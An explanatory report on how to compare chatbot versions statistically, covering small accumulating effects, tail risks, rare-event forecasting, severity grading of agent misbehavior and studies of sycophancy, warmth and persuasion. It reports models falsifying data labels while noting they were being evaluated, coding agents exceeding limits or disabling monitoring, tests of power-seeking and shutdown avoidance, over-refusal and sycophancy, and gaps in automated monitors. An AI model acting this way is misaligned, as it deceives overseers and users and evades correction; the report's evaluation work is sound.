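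The effect of a small difference also depends on the existing level of exposure. Anvari and colleagues cite an experiment by Stanley Milgram in which a group of people stood in the street looking up at an empty sky. Larger groups got more passers-by to look up, but beyond five people the increase was small. If flattery works like this, another five flattering answers a year may have little effect on a user who already gets 20.

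An effect can also have lasting consequences after it wears off. Funder and Ozer imagine someone whose job leaves her exhausted every evening, making her slightly more likely to quarrel with her husband. She recovers by the next morning, but over about 550 working days the extra quarrels could damage the marriage. Similarly, a chatbot's flattering answer could make a user briefly overconfident, and he might send an angry message or quit his job before the feeling passes.

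Funder and Ozer accept that some effects do not accumulate. Their critics differ somewhat on who bears the burden of proof. Berggren and Flake place it on researchers who claim that an effect accumulates. Anvari and colleagues place it on both sides, and also ask those who call an effect unimportant to explain which mechanisms they expect to counteract it. This more even-handed standard is better for a company, which usually has to choose a version before anyone can observe the long-term effects. If it treated a lack of evidence about those effects as proof of safety, it would approve almost every new version.

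### What longer studies have found

Primbs and colleagues ask for evidence that small effects accumulate. They criticize research on the Implicit Association Test, a test of automatic attitudes, because the test's supporters claimed that small effects add up but did not show that they do or explain how.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, tested whether the effect of violent video games on aggression accumulates, using 28 samples of young people, about 21,000 in all. The correlation between playing the games and later aggression was .059, almost the same as Abelson's figure for a single at-bat. If the effect accumulated, it should have been larger in studies that followed people for longer. It was slightly smaller, and they concluded that the length of a study made little difference. But the better-designed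 studies found almost no effect (r = .012), so there may have been no effect to accumulate.

Some studies have followed chatbot users over several weeks or months. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in the first session were less likely to take advice from a personalized chatbot than from a standard one (d = −0.35 and −0.41 for two methods of personalization). Advice-taking then rose slightly with each session in all groups, the opposite of what habituation would predict. It rose faster in one of the personalized groups, which caught up with the standard group, although the evidence for the faster rise is weak (p = .046). A one-session test would have overstated the lasting difference between that group's chatbot and the standard one.

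A difference between two groups can shrink because the comparison group changes, as well as because the effect fades. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) compares people who had either a corrective or a neutral dialogue with an AI. The advantage of the corrective dialogue shrank by 15.8 points on a 100-point scale over two months. By the main estimate, about 62% of that change came from the neutral group moving closer to the corrective group. Someone who saw only the shrinking gap would have greatly overestimated how much of the benefit people had lost.

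Comparing heavy users with light users cannot show whether effects accumulate, because the causation may run the other way. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, perhaps because lonely people use chatbots more, but the conditions the researchers assigned had no significant effect. A better test is to assign people to versions at random and check whether the groups grow further apart over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses this design with 1,400 American adults, asking those in its three AI groups to complete 12 sessions over three weeks.

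Online platforms have much more experience with long-term effects, because they run thousands of experiments a year and continue some of them for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, most of them from industry, agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases.

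The size of an effect is less stable. At Pinterest, a change involving badges at first raised daily users by 7%, but the increase later fell to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A company that extrapolates a two-week effect to a full year could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

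Exceptions to the rule about direction often involve content quality. Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first searched more to complete the same tasks, then gradually came back less often.

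Sigerson and colleagues suggest that companies may face a similar problem when they change a chatbot's model or system prompt. Flattery could be one of the exceptions, since users may enjoy it at first but trust the chatbot less once they notice it praises everything. That is a conjecture. The platforms' experiments mostly measured visits, viewing time and revenue, which can rise even if users are worse off.

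### The argument from scale

With enough users, any difference produces a large number of cases. At 10 million conversations a day, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in some behavior means 365,000 more cases a year. But a large number of users multiplies benefits as much as harms. For example, version B might flatter in 1% more of all conversations than version A, but also solve the user's problem in 0.5% more.

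| Invented example, per day | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| More flattering conversations with B | 100 | 100,000 |
| More problems solved with B | 50 | 50,000 |
| Flattering conversations per problem solved | 2 | 2 |

On both services, version B is better if solving one more problem outweighs the harm of two more flattering conversations. If N is the number of conversations, the net benefit of switching to B is

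N × (0.005 × value of a solved problem − 0.01 × harm of a flattering conversation).

A larger number of conversations makes the total effect larger, but can't turn a net benefit into a net harm. Someone who objects to version B because of "100,000 more flattering conversations a day" therefore hasn't yet shown that version B does more harm than good.

The number of users does matter when the cost of removing a flaw doesn't depend on it. Retraining a model costs about the same whether it has 10,000 conversations a day or 10 million, so a large service should be willing to fix smaller flaws. The number of users also matters for collective outcomes such as elections. A chatbot's political lean might affect the result if half the voters consult it, but is unlikely to if few people do.

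Primbs and colleagues question whether aspirin shows that small effects matter at scale. They borrow Christopher Ferguson's analogy of bulletproof vests, which would hardly change a population's death rate, since few people are ever shot at, but make a large difference to those who are. Aspirin likewise has a substantial effect on people who would otherwise have a heart attack. Psychologists usually study groups in which most people could benefit, so a small average effect in psychology may be small for everyone.

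Chatbot traffic is more like the medical case, because many conversations give a model little opportunity for harmful flattery. A 1-point gap across all conversations could come entirely from a 10-point gap in the tenth of them where people ask for personal advice. A company should check which conversations the gap comes from before multiplying the average gap by the number of users.

### What to compare a count with

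Primbs and colleagues recommend comparing an effect with its costs, with other effects in the same setting, or with a benchmark that researchers can justify. For the invented chatbot, the most obvious comparison is with the old version. At 10 million conversations a day, version A flatters users in 400,000 and version B would do so in 500,000. Allowing for the margin of error, the gap in the original test was between 0.1 and 1.9 points, so the increase could be anywhere from 10,000 to 190,000 conversations a day. That range doesn't account for differences between the test and real use.

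The company also has to know what it is counting. *Boundary conditions for the practical importance of small effects in long runs*, written in reply to Funder and Ozer, agrees that small effects can matter over time but raises the issue of construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is meant to. If most of the 100,000 conversations contain nothing worse than "Great question!", the count is a poor measure of harm. It would be more useful to count only the conversations in which the chatbot wrongly endorsed a serious decision.

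According to the reply, yearly totals also call for caution because they assume that people will use the same version for a year, and companies often replace their models sooner. If the company replaced version B after two months, the average user would have had about 83 conversations with it, with less than one extra flattering conversation compared with version A. Over a full year, the difference would be five.

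Finally, the count depends on what would happen if the company did not release version B. If users would stay with version A, 100,000 extra conversations is the right figure. If some would leave for a competitor's chatbot that flatters more than B does, holding B back would prevent fewer than 100,000 flattering conversations and could increase the total.

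## Averages and rare extremes

A count of extra flattering conversations gives every case the same weight. The failures that worry companies most are rarer and worse, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions for hours. These failures are in the tail, the rare and extreme end of a distribution of behavior, and two versions of a model with nearly the same average can have very different tails.

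### How a small shift changes the tail

Suppose a grader scores every reply for how strongly it endorses whatever the user proposes, and the company regards replies above a certain line as serious failures. If the scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the share of replies beyond a line at c is

1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table applies this formula to lines drawn 2, 3 and 4 standard deviations above the old version's average.

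| Replies per 100,000 beyond the line | 2 SD | 3 SD | 4 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2,275 | 135 | 3.2 |
| Average 0.2 SD higher | 3,590 | 256 | 7.2 |
| Spread 10% wider, same average | 3,450 | 319 | 13.8 |
| Average 0.2 SD lower, spread 10% wider | 2,275 | 181 | 6.7 |

Raising the average by 0.2 standard deviations, which only just reaches Cohen's threshold for a small effect, nearly doubles the share of results more than 3 standard deviations above the original average, from 0.135% to 0.256%. Widening the spread by 10% multiplies that share by about 2.4 with no change in the average. Both effects are larger further out. Beyond 4 standard deviations, the higher average multiplies the share by 2.3 and the wider spread multiplies it by 4.4.

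The version in the last row endorses users' proposals less on average than the old one and crosses the first line just as often, but it gives the most extreme replies twice as often. A company that looked only at the average and the first line would see an improvement or no change.

Tails are also much harder to measure than averages. With 80% power, the company needs about 400 replies per version to detect the higher average and about 860 to detect the wider spread. It needs about 21,000 per version to detect the rise from 0.135% to 0.256% in the share beyond 3 by counting those replies. The company could save a lot of work by measuring the middle of the distribution and calculating the tails from it, but only if the scores follow a bell curve.

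### Where the bell curve fails

Scores for bad behavior often can't go below zero. In its chat-interface tests, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* scored how much ChatGPT-5 escalated the emotional or narrative tone of a conversation. The average was 0.28 per turn, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. The scores must bunch near zero, with a few conversations far above the average, because a bell curve with those figures would put about a quarter of conversations below zero.

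Serious failures may also have separate causes. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is in a manic state, and that the old version encourages such users half the time and the new one 60% of the time. The rate of this failure rises from 0.05% to 0.06% of all users. If the new version is also slightly less agreeable with everyone else, average agreeableness falls. The company could not use the ordinary conversations to calculate what happens in the manic ones.

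*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this pattern. Undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and later training and guardrails make them rare. How rare depends on how well that suppression works, which may have little to do with how the model usually talks.

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of tail. A bounded tail stops at a maximum. An exponential tail shrinks by a constant factor with each step outward. The bell curve is grouped with this kind, although its tail shrinks even faster. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly, so very extreme values remain possible. The effect of a shift depends on the kind of tail. If scores follow an exponential distribution, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises the share beyond any distant threshold by 22%, compared with about 90% for a bell curve at 3 standard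 deviations above the mean. In a heavy tail, the effect of a shift fades with distance, but a wider spread still matters at every distance.

Researchers need data from the tail itself to work out which kind of tail a model has, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates easily produce false positives. It proposes checking whether the fitted curve matches the data and whether the answer changes when the researcher moves the point where the tail begins. A simpler measure is the average score among the worst 1% or 5% of replies, which financial analysts call tail value-at-risk. It shows how bad the worst replies are without assuming a tail shape, but it can't predict cases more extreme than those in the sample.

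### What it costs to measure a rare event

If a failure occurs independently in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

According to the "rule of three", if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A company that found no dangerous medical advice in 4,000 test conversations could rule out only rates above 0.075%. If the test resembles real use, there could still be up to 7,500 cases a day among 10 million daily conversations. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 test conversations without a failure.

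Apollo Research, an evaluation company, ran GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's system card. At that rate, there is an 84% chance that a test of 100 runs would include no falsification. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a test of that size was enough to detect the behavior. When the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below about 0.015%. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because its testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

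Comparing two small rates takes more data than bounding one. To tell a rate of 0.01% from a rate of 0.02% with 80% power, a company needs

n = 2.8² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

conversations per version. It would then expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. For any rare behavior, detecting a doubling takes a test large enough to produce about 24 failures in the old version, so a behavior that occurs once in a million conversations would require about 24 million of them.

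Using the same prompts for both versions helps only if both fail on the same ones. But with so few failures, people can read every flagged conversation and remove the grader's false alarms, which may well outnumber the real failures.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Companies can search for rare failures by red-teaming, which means writing prompts to provoke them. Red-teaming shows that a failure is possible but not how often users will encounter it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small test to estimate the risk. A prompt that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the hundredth attempt, so they treat each prompt as having its own level of risk. Their method has five steps.

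1. Collect a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, of the kind the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behavior. This means sampling many answers or, if the behavior is one specific text, calculating that text's probability directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
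5. For n prompts in real use, set S = 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The result is the forecast for the riskiest of the n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts in a test have an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more drops of a third bring it to 3.1 and then 2.0, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should produce the behavior about 5% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would very probably have shown no failures.

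Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 prompts designed to get instructions, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the riskiest of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In 34% of cases it was too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

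For comparison, they also extrapolated from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. Those forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The two methods' accuracy differed most for forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability. The method based on the ten highest scores was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. This is good evidence against estimating a tail from the middle of the distribution, at least for behaviors the developer has trained the model to avoid.

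A second experiment measured something closer to character. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, then asked multiple-choice questions that gave the model a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead to the misaligned choice were typically off by a factor of about 11, while forecasts based on the bell curve were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

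These errors are acceptable for learning whether a failure is likely to appear at all, but much too large for deciding whether version B fails twice as often as version A. The paper's closest test of such a comparison used the forecasts to pick which of two models would write the most effective attack for a fixed budget. The picks were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. They were right 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold.

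The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt to each model and users find new purposes for it. It also saves less sampling than it seems to, because when the behavior could take many forms, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 answers per prompt. At that rate, a test of 1,000 prompts needs at least 100,000 answers.

Later methods need fewer answers or avoid the extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It changes the model's internal activity to create a copy that often gives harmful answers, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples, the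 method can estimate a rate of about one in 10,000, at which 500 ordinary samples would probably include no harmful answer.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior using only a model's replies, so it doesn't require the access needed to change a model's internal activity, which outsiders lack. The method approaches a rare event in stages. It might find the most extreme tenth of replies, then the most extreme tenth of replies to similar prompts, and so on. Three such stages would reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the prompts were randomly generated strings of words and word fragments, and the probabilities changed considerably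 with how the strings were generated. Eshra and colleagues say the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users will see the behavior.

Both methods work by causing many failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers this a drawback for agents, since a severe failure may do damage during the test. It therefore returns to the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues and trains agents so that the forecasts become more accurate. It also points out that ordinary safety training may not improve the forecasts. If training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape, and a forecast may still underestimate the worst case.

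### Grading failures by severity

A single rate for a trait gives the same weight to a trivial lapse and a disaster. OpenAI grades misbehavior by its coding agents from 0 to 4, and the grades changed the meaning of two recent comparisons.

The first compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on replayed internal coding sessions. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehavior was of low severity. Level 3 misbehavior occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and level 4 in none. Reviewers traced much of the difference between the models to GPT-5.5 more often treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on what code it could change, or taking action when the user had only asked a question. The level 3 rates may still differ, because a rounded figure of 0.01% covers anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so one model's rate could be nearly three times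 the other's.

The second comparison covered 54,218 simulated tasks.

| Share of tasks flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | −30% |
| Severity 3 or higher | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | −53% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the second row as "roughly half as many flags". With only 107 flags in total, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 69%, but chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Neither model reached level 4, which by the rule of three limits the rate to about one in 18,000 tasks. OpenAI had found that the baseline model, GPT-5.6, went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely, so part of Astra's improvement may be a reversal of that increase.

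The boundary between levels is uncertain. OpenAI's automatic monitor assigned level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 transcripts that OpenAI had labeled level 3, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline ones. OpenAI also removed the category descriptions from the monitor's instructions to imitate unanticipated misbehavior. Fewer than half of the level-3 cases then received a 3, although 95% received at least a 2. A model version that misbehaved in unfamiliar ways could therefore receive fewer level-3 flags than its predecessor without being safer. At the time, people mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4, and OpenAI was developing ways to bring unusual lower-level cases to their attention.

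### Who decides how much worse a severe failure is

Astra improved on both mild and severe failures, so it does better overall no matter how much more a severe failure counts than a mild one. One category, searching for passwords and other credentials, did rise. When one severity level improves and the other gets worse, the conclusion depends on how much each counts.

| Invented example | Version A | Version B |
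|---|---|---|
| Mild failures | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Severe failures | 0.02% | 0.04% |

Version B's rate of mild failures is 2 points lower than version A's, but its rate of severe failures is 0.02 points higher. The two changes balance if one severe failure is as bad as 2/0.02 = 100 mild ones. If the mild failures are unnecessary compliments and the severe ones are replies that encourage suicide, almost anyone would consider a severe failure far more than 100 times as bad and keep version A. If the severe failures are merely rude replies, version B is better.

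The choice of scale can settle this question without anyone discussing it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, graders rated the strength of each instance of a behavior from 1 to 3, and the analysis added up the ratings, so the worst possible instance counted as much as three faint ones. On that scale, version B would win easily. The graders were research assistants, and their scores for the same turn correlated at only 0.41. Such disagreement is about how severe an instance is, or whether it is present at all. More training for graders would not determine how many mild cases should count as much as a severe one.

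OpenAI's own definitions describe level 3 as misbehavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 applies when the behavior is part of a broader misaligned plan. The scale thus combines how objectionable an action is with whether it is part of such a plan, so deleting a company's whole archive would be a 3 if it were not. A standard based on users' objections may also miss harm to others. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to write a cruel message to a former partner may be satisfied with the result.

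A company that wants to release a new version has an incentive to choose weights that favor that version, and the people most affected by severe failures usually have no say. Setting the weights before the results are known would reduce this temptation. If the company published the number of failures at each severity level and the ratio of weights at which the verdict changes, others could apply their own weights.

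### Opposite changes behind one average

An average can also stay the same while a model gets better in some situations and worse in others. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, looked for such changes with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether an individual patient has improved. He asked Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1, the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. For each question, he divided the change in the share of correct answers by the standard error of that change. He called the change reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below -1.96.

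Llama's overall score rose 1.6 points between the two versions, from 37.0% to 38.6%. Performance did not reliably change on 79% of all questions, mostly because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Among the 952 questions where a change was detectable, Llama got reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the overall score rose 2.8 points, with performance improving on 47% of such questions although it declined on 39%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, but both improved in the other three subjects.

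Some of these changes are noise. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions, which in the Llama comparison made a change of 2 answers in 10 count as reliable. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much in about half of cases. However, Cacioli reports that separate error estimates by difficulty made more changes count as reliable. The paper also gives two totals for Llama's changed questions, 591 and 426, so the shares are approximate. The larger shifts are more convincing. The median changed question moved by 5 answers in 10, and chance would produce a shift at least that large about 4% of the time on a question of medium difficulty.

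Another part is regression toward the middle. If the old model got a question nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the new model's score on it has little room to move except toward the middle. Cacioli argues that this can't explain why the two model families got worse in different subjects.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies questions that an old version of a model answered correctly and a new version gets wrong. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. These were not only the questions that were hardest for the old version. No single warning sign, such as low confidence or a large difference between the versions' predictions, identified them across all tasks and updates.

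Both studies measured correctness in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often a trait such as flattery shifts in opposite directions. The same reasoning does apply to character, though. In the earlier invented example, versions A and B answered the same 4,000 prompts. B flattered on 100 prompts where A did not, and A flattered on 60 where B did not. With one answer per prompt, the company can't tell whether those 160 differences reflect lasting changes or chance, but it could find out by collecting repeated answers. In Cacioli's data, comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions he classified as changed.

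Whether a change in character is an improvement can depend on the setting, whereas a right answer is always better than a wrong one. More caution, for example, may be an improvement in medical conversations and a nuisance in conversations about cooking. Opposite changes in two settings might both be good or both be bad, so the company has to judge each change in its own setting.

Comparing topics is cheaper than comparing individual prompts. In the next invented example, the overall flattery rate is the same for both versions.

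| Topic | Share of conversations | Version A | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60% | 2% | 1% |
| Writing | 30% | 5% | 4% |
| Personal advice | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| All conversations | 100% | 4% | 4% |

Version C flatters less in nine out of ten conversations but much more in the remaining tenth, which are about personal advice and where flattery probably does the most harm. A test of 4,000 conversations per version would include about 400 of these, enough to detect the rise from 13% to 22%. The company has to confirm any apparent change on new data unless it chose the topic beforehand, just as it does when it tests many traits. An average over traits can also hide a change, as when Kaplan's overall score barely moved while self-interest shifted sharply.

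### Long conversations

Averages over a conversation don't show when a behavior occurs. In the 20-turn conversations of *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the user to outside help at very similar rates overall. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is much better for someone whose delusions deepen during the conversation. These patterns are rough estimates because they come from only 14 conversations with each model, in which another language model played the user.

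Tests that score only a first reply miss such patterns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior built from real user messages, cites earlier research showing that most humanlike behaviors of language models first appear after several turns. It therefore adds 229 conversations in which the opening turn is harmless and the first violation comes later.

### Consistency over repeated tries

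Users who rely on a model every day also care whether it behaves well every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency on 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants. A model succeeds on a family only if it answers correctly all 16 times, four for each variant.

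| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 97.8% | 91.2% | 6.6 points |
| Correct on all 16 tries | 92.4% | 63.0% | 29.4 points |

Both rows describe the same answers, but the second gap is larger because a single mistake makes the whole family count as failed. The second gap is more relevant if one failure would ruin the result, as in an automated process that nobody checks, and the first is more relevant if each failure does about as much harm as any other.

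If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every task, the models would have got all 16 right only 70% and 23% of the time. They did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain tasks. Averaged over 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts a model failed on every try and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

The same distinction matters for flattery. If version B flatters at random in 5% of conversations, 44% of users will see no flattery in 16 conversations, compared with 52% for version A at 4%. If version B instead flatters every time on the same 5% of topics, many users will never see it and a few will see it constantly. Flattery tied to specific topics is easier to find and correct, because the same prompt always triggers it.

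One of the exam's results already concerns character, since Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of these harmless requests. Counting those refusals as correct would have raised its score on all 16 tries from 63.0% to 67.4%, so a refusal rate that looks negligible on single tries lowered its consistency by more than 4 points.

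## What a behavioral difference does to people

A trait rate describes a model's replies, and a change in it matters only through how those replies affect people. The replies may change what users believe or decide, how they feel, and how much they trust or depend on the chatbot. These effects are hard to guess from the replies alone. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 249 researchers predicted what would happen when people discussed a decision with a chatbot that tended to take their side. About 82% expected the chatbot to push people further toward the choice they already favored, but in the experiment it moved them away from that choice.

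### Dose and response

A dose-response relation gives the average outcome at each level of exposure, as when doctors plot blood pressure against the dose of a drug. For a chatbot, the dose might be the share p of conversations in which it flatters. If f(p) is the average outcome for users at that share, replacing version A with version B changes the outcome by

f(5%) − f(4%).

If one model's flattery rate is 4% and another's is 5%, the rates alone don't determine how much more harm the second model does. If harm grows steadily with flattery, the extra percentage point does a little harm. But if harm begins only above some level, the extra point may do none, unless that level is between 4% and 5%.

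The dose can rise because version B flatters in more conversations or because it flatters more strongly in each one. Most experiments make a large change in strength and compare two groups, which gives only two points on the dose-response curve.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a randomly assigned version of GPT-4o, either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Afterward, the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. In the other two experiments, people read a single reply about an imagined conflict,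 and the effects were one and a half to three times as large. People filled in the questionnaires right after the conversation or reply, so the results measure intentions, not whether anyone later apologized.

The two versions differed greatly. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The first endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. The second was probably harsher than any assistant on the market, so part of the measured effect may be due to its criticism.

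*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* avoids this problem by comparing sycophantic AI with a neutral version, with a second pass to remove validating language. In its three-week trial, 1,364 adults discussed personal problems with one of three versions or had no chatbot. The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). The gap between their willingness to seek advice from friends and family and their willingness to seek it from the chatbot was also smaller (d = 0.19). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in intellectual humility.

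The third version, which looked for flaws in users' reasoning, was the closest these trials came to testing candor. People who used it were less certain of their views after a conversation than the sycophantic group, and their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no different.

Even the sycophantic and neutral versions probably differ more than most successive releases do, since ordinary models lean toward sycophancy and the researchers had to edit it out of the neutral version. They also chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

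*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested a smaller difference in behavior. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, such as how much money to save or give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to help them feel confident in that leaning, or no chatbot. Although 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. This is probably because slanted advice still contains useful information, and people who know that chatbots flatter partly discount what they say.

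With the more sycophantic chatbot, the supporting share rose to 77% and choices came only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit but did not make people more extreme than if they had decided alone. None of the 102 other models in the study's market comparison was as sycophantic as this version.

The study also compared two OpenAI models, running half the conversations on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o brought choices closer by 0.18 standard deviations and GPT-5.2 by 0.24, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .21).

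### Warmth and companionship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured a dose-response curve directly. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" on a scale from −1 to +1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at +1 it joked, claimed feelings and acted like a friend. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for a conversation every weekday over four weeks.

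On 100-point scales, people found the warm settings 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones and felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. They were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. They did not find the warm settings more helpful, and their emotional health after a month differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a setting of about +0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. Comparing only the two extremes would therefore have missed much of the effect. Participants could also choose to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot when the study ended. The number who did so did not differ significantly between the warm and cold halves of the scale, because goodbyes were common both at +0.5 and at the coldest setting.

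Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 released models on the scale. The typical 2025 model was at about +0.28, and models had grown warmer by roughly one point a year on a ten-point rating. If this curve holds for commercial assistants, a slightly warmer release would increase attachment, but the same change to a model already past the peak would reduce it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab whose findings on heavy users came up earlier. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text, with a neutral voice or with a more emotionally engaging voice. Comparing the two voices comes closest to comparing characters. After adjustment for time spent, the voices' effects differed by about 0.01 points on a four-point loneliness scale and by 0.04 points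 on a five-point emotional dependence scale.

Both voices did slightly better than text, but that result depends on adjusting for time spent. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and used text for 4.4, and heavier use was correlated with worse outcomes. If the voice causes people to stay longer, adjusting for time removes part of its effect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

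### Persuasion by two releases of GPT-4o

The clearest evidence that successive versions of a model can affect people differently comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how far 19 models could shift the opinions of 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the August 2024 release of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 release moved them by 11.8. When the two releases were compared directly, the gap was 3.5 points.

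The two releases had the same name and, as far as the researchers could tell, the same size, but their later training differed. The researchers estimated that building a model with 100 times the computing power of the largest ones would add only 3.2 points. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained a month later.

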